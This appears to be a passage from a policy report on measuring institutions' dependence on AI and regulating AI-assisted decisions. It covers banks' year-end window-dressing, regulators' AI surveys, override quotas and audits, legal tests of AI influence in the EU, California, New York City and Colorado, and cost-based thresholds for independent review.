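The Basel scores use year-end figures, which gives banks a reason to make themselves look smaller on that date, a practice regulators call window-dressing. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) covers 70 of the largest banks from 2010 to 2022. It compares banks close to a bucket boundary, where a slightly lower score could save a lot of capital, with banks further away, before and after the capital rules took effect in 2016.

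The two groups had behaved much alike before the rules. Afterward, the banks near a boundary made significantly larger year-end cuts in over-the-counter derivatives, contracts that two parties trade directly instead of on an exchange. The researchers attribute cuts of about €30 trillion in the contracts' face value to the rules, around 5% of the world total and half of the usual year-end dip. A later summary, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), gives a range of 3% to 5%. Derivatives make up only 6.67% of the score, so even a small weight was enough to change banks' behavior.

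Year-end cuts can also put banks in the wrong bucket. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that these cuts lowered capital requirements for up to 13 European Union banks between 2014 and 2020, and kept three off the list. Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found that systemically important banks reduced their exposures about twice as strongly at year-end as other large banks did, and rebuilt them more strongly in the new year.

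The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, disputes this. Its article *GSIB scores and window dressing* argues that US data from 2018 to 2023 contain no clear evidence of systematic window-dressing. Those years all fall after the capital rules took effect, so the data can't show whether the rules changed anything. The association could still be right about some American banks, because the study of 70 banks measured an average across 16 jurisdictions.

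The Basel Committee (2024) proposed replacing most year-end figures with averages over the year. The latest scores on its website still use data from the end of 2024. The US Federal Reserve proposed averaging some indicators and softening the jumps at bucket boundaries (Federal Register, 2026). A regulator starting to measure AI dependence could avoid the problem with year-end figures by using averages or random dates from the beginning.

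### What financial authorities collect

Finance probably has the most developed monitoring of AI of any sector, and that monitoring is still at an early stage. In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board asked its members how they monitor AI and got 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. A large majority of the respondents collected some data on adoption.

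Some authorities use the definition of AI from the OECD or the EU's AI Act, some have their own, and a few have none, so their adoption rates aren't comparable. Banks also differ in how they report models they buy and then modify. Some report them as a third party's and others as their own, which directly affects any measure of reliance on suppliers.

Slightly more than half of the surveys were voluntary. Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year, and none more often, which is slow for a technology that changes within months. The US Census Bureau publishes business survey results on AI every two weeks, but its coverage of the largest financial institutions is uneven.

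Authorities also found it hard to judge which AI services are critical. To do so, they need to know how a system fits into a firm's operations and which other firms rely on the same supplier, model or training data. A tool that reads payslips may look like ordinary office software on a survey form, even if a lender can't approve any loans without it. The Board thinks surveys alone may not provide this information.

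Where direct figures are missing, the Board suggests proxy indicators, such as patents, job advertisements and spending on technology, but these can mislead. The largest American banks filed more than 1,400 AI patent applications over ten years, but AI's share of their patents leveled off in the last three. Around the same time, AI adoption in British finance, as measured by survey, rose sharply. The countries and firms differ, but it seems unlikely that American banks' use of AI also leveled off.

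Some of the proposed improvements would take little extra work. Members recommended asking a few high-value questions, sharing answers between regulators and adding AI questions to existing reports. One authority got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey, which it attributed to the survey's simple questions.

Authorities elsewhere appear to know less. The survey behind the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) reached well beyond the Board's members. Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports that only 24% of the authorities surveyed collected data on the industry's adoption of AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. The contrast with the Board's "large majority" probably reflects who answered, because the Board has members from 24 countries and jurisdictions,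 including the main financial centers.

### Authorities for hospitals, employers and courts

Health, employment and court authorities have no well-known equivalent of the Board's survey, though some collect relevant data. In health care, the American Hospital Association's survey is the closest to a regular national measure. The Financial Stability Board notes that the international association of insurance supervisors is gathering data on AI in insurance, which could in time include health insurers.

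Dependence on AI is harder to measure in hiring, because employers don't usually need a license to hire people. A bank supervisor has a list of banks and receives regular reports from them, so it can add a question about AI. Most countries have no such supervisor for hiring, so general business surveys are the obvious substitute. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026) covers British businesses' adoption of AI, the barriers they face and the effects across sectors. A survey like this could ask employers what share of their job applications AI had ranked.

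Court administrators could count the files that contain a risk score. But judges would have good reason to object if a government ministry demanded records of how each of them used AI, since the government is often a party in their cases. A court's own statistical office, or a university working with it, would be a better choice to collect these records.

### When reviewers have a quota

All these measures become less reliable once someone is rewarded or punished for the result, a problem often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. An override quota is a good example because it sounds like a way to guarantee human oversight.

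Suppose an AI gets 20 of every 1,000 cases wrong, and each case has only two possible answers. A careful reviewer corrects 15 of the errors and leaves every correct output alone, so the override rate is 1.5% and five wrong decisions remain. A regulator who considers 1.5% suspiciously low then requires reviewers to override at least 5%. To comply, the reviewer overrides another 35 outputs at random. This results in about 40 wrong decisions, twice as many as there would be without any review.

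Reviewers could also meet the quota with trivial changes, such as extending a predicted nursing-home stay from 16 days to 17. The override rate would then look acceptable even though the patient would still go home too early.

Other indicators have similar weaknesses. A bank under pressure to use more suppliers could buy the same model under three brand names. An insurer that knows its regulator will examine December's decisions could bring in extra doctors that month, much as banks reduce their derivatives positions at year-end.

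Random audits make this kind of preparation harder. If a bank reduces its activity for one week a year, a randomly chosen date has a one in 52 chance of falling in that week. Auditors can also re-examine the decisions. In the quota example, they would find that about 35 of the 50 overrides were wrong.

The sample has to be large enough to catch omissions. Suppose a lender leaves the AI score out of its records in 5% of cases where staff used it. Auditors who check 20 randomly chosen cases have a 36% chance of finding none of these omissions. If they check 100, the chance is 0.6%.

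### Access to decision logs

Auditors could do much more with a log of each decision that records the AI's output, the model version, when the reviewer saw the output, what the reviewer decided and the final result. A regulator could use these logs to calculate coverage and override rates without a survey, and to look for signs of gaming. For example, if overrides jump in the last two days of every month, reviewers are probably filling a quota.

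Logs alone can't measure influence or show whether a decision was right. Institutions also write their own logs, so auditors would have to compare some entries with the original files and interview staff.

The workload is a reasonable objection, but it depends on what the figures are for. If a doctor needs half an hour to re-examine a case, a random sample of 400 cases from a whole country takes 200 hours, while 400 cases from each of 1,000 hospitals take 200,000 hours. A government could therefore start with a picture of the sector, which takes far less time than a reliable grade for every hospital. The Basel Committee limits the burden differently, by applying its standard disclosure requirement only to banks with exposures above €200 billion. An exemption like that would distort the results where small institutions use AI differently from large ones.

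Confidentiality is a more serious objection. Decision logs contain medical histories, debts and criminal records. Fraudsters could use a log of a fraud model's outputs to learn how to evade the model, and a log of a judge's questions to a chatbot could expose the judge's thinking before the ruling. Suppliers will also say that the outputs reveal trade secrets, which is sometimes true.

Bank regulators share data differently depending on how sensitive it is. The Basel Committee (2025) published each bank's main indicators along with the cutoff, while the Bank of England published its 2024 AI survey results only in anonymous, grouped form. For the study of year-end cuts, Naylor and colleagues could analyze confidential bank data only on the premises of the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee. Researchers could work with decision logs in the same way and take away only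 totals. The totals would need checking before release, because a figure for "hospitals in the county" identifies the hospital if there is only one.

Even with secure rooms, a log can become evidence against the institution that keeps it. UnitedHealth has to hand over its AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, but a company without such a board would have had none to hand over. If logging is voluntary, the institutions with the most to hide will probably keep the fewest records, so the sector's figures will look better than they should. A legal duty to keep logs would reduce this problem, although some staff would presumably discuss awkward matters by phone to avoid creating a record.

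## Legal definitions of how much AI influence counts

A law that gives people rights over AI-assisted decisions has to define how much the AI must contribute before those rights apply. The table lists six important tests, roughly from narrowest to broadest. None sets a numerical cutoff.

| Law or rule | Operative words | Decisions it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Legal or similarly significant decisions in the EU | In force since 2018 |
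| California privacy regulations | "substantially replace" human decision-making | Significant decisions by larger businesses | Duties begin January 1, 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions | Hiring and promotion | Enforced since July 2023 |
| White House memorandum M-25-21 | "a principal basis" | Decisions by US federal agencies | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
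| EU AI Act, Article 6 | "materially influencing the outcome" | Listed uses, including hiring, credit and courts | Negotiators agreed to delay the start from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | "materially influence" | Seven areas, including jobs and loans | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with enforcement on hold |

### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". An organization can make such a decision about someone only if it has their explicit consent, needs the decision for a contract, or has specific legal authority.

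Under guidelines that European data protection regulators finalized in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result. Otherwise, a company could escape the rule by paying someone to click "approve" on everything. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly covers decisions with "no meaningful human involvement".

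In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to companies that only supply a score. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after getting her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA explained its method to her only in broad terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

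The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. That doesn't establish how much the score influenced lenders, because a lender that also checks income and debts might have refused most of the same people without the score. The ruling doesn't define "strongly", so it is unclear whether Article 22 would apply if a lender departed from the score in, say, one case out of ten.

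In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a contract decision even if a person could have made it. The proposal keeps the word "solely".

### Tests of whether AI replaces a person

California's regulations apply to technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business falls outside the regulations if someone involved in the decision knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business can meet all three conditions even if its reviewers agree with the AI every time.

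New York City's hiring law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgment. Employers that use one must get an independent audit for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's rules narrowed the definition to three situations:

- The employer relies on the AI output alone.
- The output carries more weight than any other single criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

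The result of comparing weights depends on how the employer divides its criteria. Suppose an employer gives 40% of the weight to the interview, 35% to an AI score and 25% to references. The AI score isn't the heaviest criterion, so the law doesn't apply. If the employer splits the interview into "communication" and "experience" at 20% each, the AI score becomes the heaviest and the law applies, although every applicant gets the same total as before. An employer could also split the AI score in two to avoid the law.

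The White House memorandum requires federal agencies to apply safeguards when an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use and a way to appeal. A decision can have more than one principal basis, so an output may qualify even if an official also relied heavily on something else.

### Classifying a system before anyone uses it

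The EU's AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants, assessing borrowers and helping judges interpret facts and law. A system for one of these uses is "high-risk" and must meet strict requirements, unless it poses no significant risk of harm because, for example, it doesn't materially influence decisions. The exemption is meant for narrow tasks such as sorting documents or polishing work a person has already finished.

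The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their job performance or finances. Nearly every tool that scores applicants or borrowers is therefore high-risk, no matter how little its users consider the score.

Classification under the Act depends on a system's intended purpose, and the company that makes the system usually classifies it before any customer has used it. At that stage there is no data on how often the output changes decisions, so the company has to predict the system's influence. A company that claims the exemption must document its reasons.

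### Colorado's two-part definition

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. The governor signed it on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. An AI output "materially influences" a decision if it meets both parts of a definition:

- It is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision. "De minimis" is a legal term for something too small to matter.
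- It "affects the outcome", for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending.

"Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" of AI don't count. When a covered system contributes to an unfavorable decision, the company has 30 days to describe the AI's role. The affected person can then ask for corrections to inaccurate data and for a human review, which the company must provide where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". A company would have to test its reviewers with wrong outputs to know whether they follow this rule.

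The statute covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits, but doesn't name courts. Most of its duties don't apply to hospitals, health insurers and other organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers. These organizations only have to give patients a general notice that they use such technology, plus some details when it helps decide who gets financial assistance. The exemption also covers their contractors, so a nursing-home prediction tool like nH Predict would probably fall outside most of the law.

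Fraud-prevention technology is also exempt, so an agency could refuse benefit claims because software flagged them as possible fraud, without owing the claimants an explanation under this law. Of the four sectors, the law mainly applies to hiring and lending.

### Trivial influence or substantial influence

The statute doesn't define "de minimis", but it lets the attorney general adopt presumptions, examples and objective indicators to clarify "materially influence". In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered the public two versions.

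| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is de minimis if | It had only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" | It was "not a substantial factor" |
| If other factors mattered more | The output can still count | The output may not count if they played a "significantly larger role" |
| Evidence a company could use to show the output didn't count | The decision-maker recorded a judgment before seeing the output, never saw it, decided against it, or applied a documented cutoff such as a minimum grade average | The decision-maker had the authority and knowledge to decide, and analyzed substantial other information that supported the result |

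Suppose an employer scores candidates out of 80 for the interview and adds up to 20 points from an AI tool. One candidate gets 60 for the interview and 10 from the AI, totaling 70. Another gets the job with 58 and 15, totaling 73. The AI's points decided the result, so they weren't trivial, and Standard 1 would cover them. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interview played a significantly larger role because it counted for four times as much. An output can therefore decide a close case without being a "substantial factor".

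Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, judged that companies could more easily stay outside the law under Standard 2. Ogletree Deakins (2026), an employment law firm, expected Standard 1 to cover a large share of employers' AI uses. Business groups had already been pressing for a higher threshold. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, complained that Colorado's statute had a "significantly lower threshold" than California's regulations.

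Under both versions, the state would presume that a score or recommendation had materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it or used it to screen information, and it was consistent with the outcome. The company could then present evidence to the contrary.

### What an employer has to prove

The attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, 2026, after a revised draft in October had used Standard 2. When an AI tool produces an output about a person, such as a rank or score, and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process", the state presumes that the output mattered to the decision (as quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*).

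In an example from the rules, a hiring manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the interviews and the review of work samples. A manager who hired the top name on the AI's list without looking at anything else could not rebut it.

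An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI output
- had enough time to do so
- had the authority and expertise to reach their own conclusion.

Evidence that the decision departed from the AI output also helps. For example, an employer can point out that the manager rejected an applicant the software had ranked first.

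Staney, who writes about recruiting, notes that companies bought these tools so that recruiters could review candidates faster. Under the new rules, that speed can count against the companies, because a recruiter who spends 20 seconds on each of 300 applications will struggle to show independent review, whatever the job description says about their authority.

### Objections from business and privacy groups

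The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, welcomed the choice of Standard 2 but objected to the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the Chamber that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger it, so Crenshaw says the draft "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". The Chamber wanted the state to drop the presumption based on agreement and assess the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent work directly. It also asked for an exemption for tools that only apply fixed rules set by people.

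In comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) criticized the draft as too weak. EPIC called the rules a positive step, but its lawyer Kara Williams testified at the October hearing that many of them would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility" for causing harm.

The Chamber is right that agreement is poor evidence of influence. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation in about 755 of every 1,000 cases, but seeing it probably changed only about 56 decisions. A presumption based on agreement would cover all 755 and would be wrong about 93% of them. (Colorado's law wouldn't apply to bail hearings, but the same problem could arise with loans or jobs.)

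Removing the presumption would still leave the problem that nobody can tell which 56 decisions changed. "Affects the outcome" is a counterfactual test, like the definition of influence, but the statute applies it to one decision about one person. Even a randomized trial can't show what would have happened to a particular applicant without the score, and the recruiter can't know either.

The presumption determines which side loses when this evidence is missing. Without it, a rejected applicant or the attorney general would have to prove what a recruiter was thinking, mostly from records the employer chose to keep. Putting the burden on the employer seems fair, since the employer can easily keep notes and the applicant can't. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) pointed out that either version of the standard could require organizations to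 preserve evidence of independent judgment.

### What the rebuttal evidence can miss

Time, authority and expertise make independent judgment possible but don't guarantee it. Participants in the University of Washington résumé experiment didn't have to follow the AI, but many followed recommendations they considered poor. A recruiter who satisfied every item on Colorado's list could be just as likely to do the same.

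A decision can differ from an AI system's output and still be heavily influenced by it. For example, a physician who planned a 24-day stay might shorten it to 18 days after seeing a prediction of 16, so the patient loses six days because of the prediction. Evidence that people disagreed with the output, which Colorado considers, is therefore more useful for yes-or-no decisions than for amounts such as credit limits or salaries.

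Standard 1 listed one kind of evidence that measures influence more directly, a judgment the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output. Standard 2 didn't list it, although Crenshaw notes that the October draft accepted other evidence from the time of the decision. Employers could still record these earlier judgments, but the choice of Standard 2 gave them less reason to.

### The xAI lawsuit

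Colorado can't yet enforce any of this. On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 law. xAI claimed that the law violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was unconstitutionally vague and denied equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. This was the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

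On April 27, the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) put the case on hold while legislators reconsidered the law. It gave xAI 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would block the law while the case continues. The state can't penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, including SB 26-189.

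If the deadline runs from the adoption on November 19, xAI has until December 17. On December 3, however, Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final, so the deadline could be later. The law takes effect on January 1, and companies will probably have to decide how to comply without knowing when the state can enforce it or whether the court will block it. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, had asked the state not to enforce the rules until January 2028.

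### Three decisions under six tests

The table applies each test to three people who use AI at work. A recruiter interviews a candidate, then sees an AI score and makes a decision. A loan officer has the authority to disagree with a credit model but always follows it. A judge reads an AI summary of a long case file, looks at some of the original documents, and then issues a ruling. The table uses only each test's wording about influence and ignores its limits on where and in which sectors it applies.

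| Test | Recruiter | Loan officer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: "solely" | No | Yes | No |
| California: "substantially replace" | No, if the recruiter understands the score and weighs it with the interview | Yes | No |
| New York City: "substantially assist or replace" | Only if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules the recruiter | Yes | No; a summary isn't a score, classification or recommendation |
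| US federal: "a principal basis" | Probably not | Yes | Only if the ruling rests mainly on the summary |
| EU AI Act: "materially influencing" | Yes, because the tool profiles candidates | Yes, because the tool profiles borrowers | Unclear |
| Colorado: "materially influence" | Presumed, but the employer can probably rebut it | Presumed, with little chance of rebuttal | Probably not |

All six tests cover the loan officer, mainly because the officer does no independent work. They would cover the officer even if the model had little influence, because they depend mostly on how the officer decided.

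In practice, fewer laws would apply to the officer. New York City's law covers only hiring and promotion, and the federal memorandum covers only government agencies. California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law, which excludes data on many consumer loans. National Law Review gives credit scoring "without real human review" as an example of what California's definition covers, but that doesn't help a borrower whose data is exempt.

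In New York and Colorado, the recruiter's legal position depends on details that an outsider would struggle to verify. New York's rules cover the employer if the score reverses the recruiter's opinion, but may not if it only confirms it. Colorado's presumption applies only if the employer reviews the output before or during the decision, so a recruiter who made a final decision before opening the score wouldn't trigger it. The AI Act avoids these questions by regulating the tool whatever the recruiter does with it, but this means a company has the same obligations whether its recruiters follow the score or ignore it.

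Colorado's law mostly doesn't cover a judge's use of AI summaries. It exempts tools that people use solely to summarize or organize information for human review of administrative processing. Even if that exemption didn't fit a court ruling, the law's list of covered areas doesn't include courts. A tool that also predicted, for example, that a defendant was likely to miss a hearing would do more than summarize, but the law still wouldn't cover its use in court.

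The AI Act lists a tool as high-risk if it helps a judge interpret the facts, but not if it only does preparatory work such as indexing the file. A tool that summarizes the file can easily do both. If the summary leaves out the one document that supports the defendant's account, it could change the ruling more than a risk score would. Most of these tests were written for scores and recommendations, so they are weakest for summaries, which are now common.

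### When New York employers judged for themselves

Under New York City's law, employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the legal definition. An employer that decides its tool does not meet the definition has no duty to report that decision.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the bias audits and notices that the law requires. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

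The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used AI in hiring, and others may have concluded that a recruiter's judgment outweighed their tool's score. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Employers also had a reason to read the law narrowly, since a published audit could reveal bias and lead to a lawsuit.

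The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit found that New York City's consumer protection department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and had received only two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. So few complaints are to be expected when most applicants don't know whether software scored them. People who wanted to complain could also have trouble getting through, because the city's 311 hotline misdirected about three-quarters of the auditors' test calls on the subject.

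The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors were also working from outside the companies, so they could identify only potential violations, but the difference suggests that the city's review was not very thorough.

Colorado's presumption should make it harder for an employer to declare itself exempt, because the employer needs evidence for the claim. But someone has to ask for that evidence, and applicants can't sue under the new law. Enforcement is up to the attorney general, who must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law in the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee.

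## Where to set a threshold for independent review

Under most of these laws, an institution decides for itself whether its use of AI counts, and outsiders check that decision later, if at all. In an independent review, someone other than the system's developer or the institution using it examines the system and how staff use it. Few governments could afford to review every hospital, lender, employer and court each year, so they need a way to choose which ones to review. One option is a threshold, the value of an indicator at which review becomes compulsory.

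### What a reviewer can examine

| Form of review | What the reviewer does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of outcomes | Compares past decisions with later events, or asks experts to re-examine a random sample | Why the errors happened |
| Model validation | Tests the model's data, assumptions and accuracy | What staff do with the output |
| Test of human oversight | Plants wrong outputs among real ones and counts how many staff correct | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
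| Inspection by a regulator | Demands records, interviews staff and orders changes | Anything the institution didn't record and staff don't mention |

A sepsis warning tool from Epic, the health-records company, shows why a developer's own figures aren't enough. Tobin-Miyaji's *Assessing the Assessments* reports that Epic marketed the tool as 76–83% accurate. A later study of 27,000 patients put its accuracy at about 63%, on a scale where 50% is no better than chance. The tool missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

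Those figures describe the tool. The harm to patients also depends on how many of the missed cases nurses and doctors noticed themselves, and a hospital would need to test its staff to find that out.

### What makes a reviewer independent

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* usefully defines "effective challenge" to a bank's model as critical analysis by experts who know enough to question it, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough influence to get it changed. A university statistician may be well qualified and independent of the bank, but the review achieves little if managers can ignore the report.

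Under this guidance, a bank's own employees can validate its models. The regulators warn about conflicts of interest between the staff who build models and those who validate them, but they put more weight on the rigor of the validation than on who reports to whom. Internal validation may be enough to protect the bank's money, since the bank loses if a model misjudges its loans. It is a less convincing safeguard when the losses fall on applicants or patients, who have no say over the reviewer.

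Outside reviewers can have conflicts of interest too. An auditor who earns $200,000 a year from a hospital has a reason not to upset it, and the auditors whom New York City employers hire to check their software for bias have the same incentive. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning auditors, paying them from a common fund and fixing each appointment at, say, three years. A reviewer who uses a language model to check decisions should avoid the model that helped make them and any model that tends to make the same mistakes.

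### The argument for a threshold

The case for basing review on dependence has four premises:

1. Decisions with grave consequences need an effective check.
2. As an institution comes to depend more on AI, its usual check, a competent person who looks at the case, gets weaker.
3. Some indicator tracks that weakening.
4. Above some value of the indicator, review is worth its cost.

Almost everyone agrees that a decision about jail or cancer treatment needs a check, but it is less obvious why the use of AI should trigger one. Human decisions are often worse than the software's and less closely examined. In one study, most bail judges did worse than the software they overruled, and no one tests a doctor's intuition before the doctor starts relying on it. If the threshold were based on dependence, inspectors could review a hospital with a well-tested warning system but not one where tired staff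 miss patients the system would have caught. This could also discourage the second hospital from buying the system.

This is a good reason to examine human decisions too, but it doesn't justify leaving AI unexamined. Doctors make different mistakes from one another, so a colleague may catch them, while a flawed model can repeat its mistake in every similar case. Examining a model also takes less work per decision, because one validation can cover 100,000 decisions.

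Greater dependence on AI doesn't always weaken the usual check. A hospital could use AI for every patient while its nurses still caught nearly all the errors, and software that flags a doctor's unusual prescription adds a check. Deference and lost fallback capacity weaken the check much more reliably than coverage does. Staff who accept wrong outputs, or who can no longer do the work unaided, are a weaker check almost by definition. A threshold on coverage alone would therefore be hard to justify. Laws should still apply to systems that only assist people, as Tobin-Miyaji argues, because people tend to rely too much on automated systems.

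It is harder to find an indicator that tracks the weakening. Override rates can look the same for good and bad reviewers, and institutions can manipulate them. Planting errors tests the check directly, but an institution that runs its own test has an interest in planting easy ones. If the regulator runs the test instead, it has to do part of a review to find out whether a review is necessary. A threshold therefore saves less work than it seems to, but the argument for one still holds. Doctors accept a similar arrangement when they use a cheap blood test to decide who needs a scan.

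An alternative to the last premise is to let potential harm, rather than dependence, trigger review. An AI that changes 1% of cancer diagnoses might be worth reviewing, while a hospital's AI parking system wouldn't be, even if the hospital found it impossible to replace. Regulators can also judge potential harm before anyone uses a system, when there is no data on dependence.

A threshold for independent review has to consider potential harm first, but harm alone excludes few institutions in these four sectors, because nearly every one makes decisions that can seriously damage someone's life. If 1,000 similar hospitals use sepsis warnings, the potential harm to a patient is about the same in each. Measuring dependence can then help a regulator find the hospitals where a wrong warning is most likely to go unnoticed. The threshold should therefore combine harm and dependence.

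### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a review costs $200,000, an undetected failure costs $5 million, and review prevents half of such failures. If p is the probability of a failure during the period the review covers, the review saves an average of 0.5 × $5 million × p. It pays for itself when that is more than $200,000:

p > 200,000 ÷ (0.5 × 5,000,000) = 8%

The threshold is sensitive to the other figures. If review prevents only a quarter of failures, the chance of failure has to be twice as high, or 16%, for the review to pay for itself. If ten hospitals use the same model, one flaw could cost $5 million at each of them. A single $200,000 review that prevents half of such failures would then pay for itself at a 0.8% chance of failure. That is a strong reason to review widely shared models even if no single hospital depends on them heavily.

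The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. If patients bear $4.5 million of the $5 million loss, the hospital bears only $500,000. A hospital that considered just its own finances would pay for the review only if p were above 80%. Between 8% and 80%, the review is worth it for society but not for the hospital, so a law would have to require it.

Regulators seldom know p. The failures in question are ones that nobody detected, so a clean record may only mean that nobody looked. Even complete records would often be too few to estimate p well. Suppose a regulator knew that 30 similar hospitals had gone a year without a failure. If the true probability were 9.5%, there would still be a one in 20 chance of seeing no failures, so the regulator couldn't rule out a probability above 8%. Older records help only if the system stays the same, but suppliers update their models, and hospitals'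 staff and patients change. People also have to agree on what counts as a failure, because a model that is slightly too pessimistic about thousands of borrowers may do more damage than one that fails spectacularly for a day.

### What 100 cases can't settle

A regulator could avoid estimating p by setting a cutoff on an indicator. For example, a law could require review of any institution whose staff override fewer than 5% of AI outputs. The override rate is a poor indicator, but any indicator measured as a percentage has the same sampling problem.

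An auditor checks 100 cases at one institution and finds two overrides. The estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. The true rate could be on either side of the cutoff, so the auditor can't classify the institution. If the auditor finds six overrides in 300 cases, the estimate is still 2%, but the interval is about 0.7% to 4.3%, which is entirely below the cutoff. For an institution with a rate of 4%, the auditor would need a sample of roughly 2,000 cases.

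If the regulator ignores the interval and compares only the estimate with 5%, it will misclassify many institutions. With samples of 100, about 28% of institutions whose true override rate is 6% would show four or fewer overrides and be reviewed unnecessarily. About 37% of those with a true rate of 4% would show at least five and avoid a review they should have had.

The law therefore has to specify whether the institution or the regulator bears the burden of proof. It could require review unless the institution shows that its override rate is above 5%, or only when the regulator shows that the rate is below 5%. An institution with two overrides in 100 cases would face review under the first rule but not under the second. Small employers would often face review under the first rule because they don't make enough decisions in a year to show that their rate is above 5%.

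### Numerical cutoffs in other laws

The EU's rules on technology suppliers to finance use numbers as a first filter. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024), supervisors count only services that support a financial firm's critical or important functions. A supplier passes the filter if it meets tests of three kinds:

- **Reach:** it serves at least 10% of the firms in some category, such as banks, and those firms hold at least 10% of the category's assets.
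- **Importance of its customers:** it serves enough systemically important institutions. For banks, one global institution is enough, as are three others on the EU's lists.
- **Substitutability:** for at least 10% of the firms in some category, no other supplier has the capacity to take over, or switching would be very difficult.

Supervisors then assess factors such as how badly firms would suffer if the service stopped. The regulation's preamble says the first step is meant to select suppliers for closer analysis, but gives no reason for choosing 10%.

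Requiring both shares to reach 10% could exempt an important supplier from review. Suppose a country group has 1,000 banks and one supplier serves the 50 largest, which hold 80% of the assets. The supplier serves only 5% of the banks, so it doesn't meet the threshold for banks, although it might meet it in another category, such as insurers.

In November 2025, European supervisors named the first 19 critical technology suppliers to financial firms, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to the law firm TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. The supervisors used the registers of technology contracts that these firms must keep, and let each supplier respond before making a final decision (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). A government that wanted to apply a 10%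 rule to hospitals or employers would first need similar registers of their technology contracts.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including a yearly independent audit. That cutoff is 10% of the EU's population, described in the law's preamble as a significant share (Prighter, *Recital 76*). The Commission must adjust the cutoff if the population changes by at least 5% (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Legislators also asked for an early review in case the threshold needed changing, which the European Commission (2025) covered in a November report.

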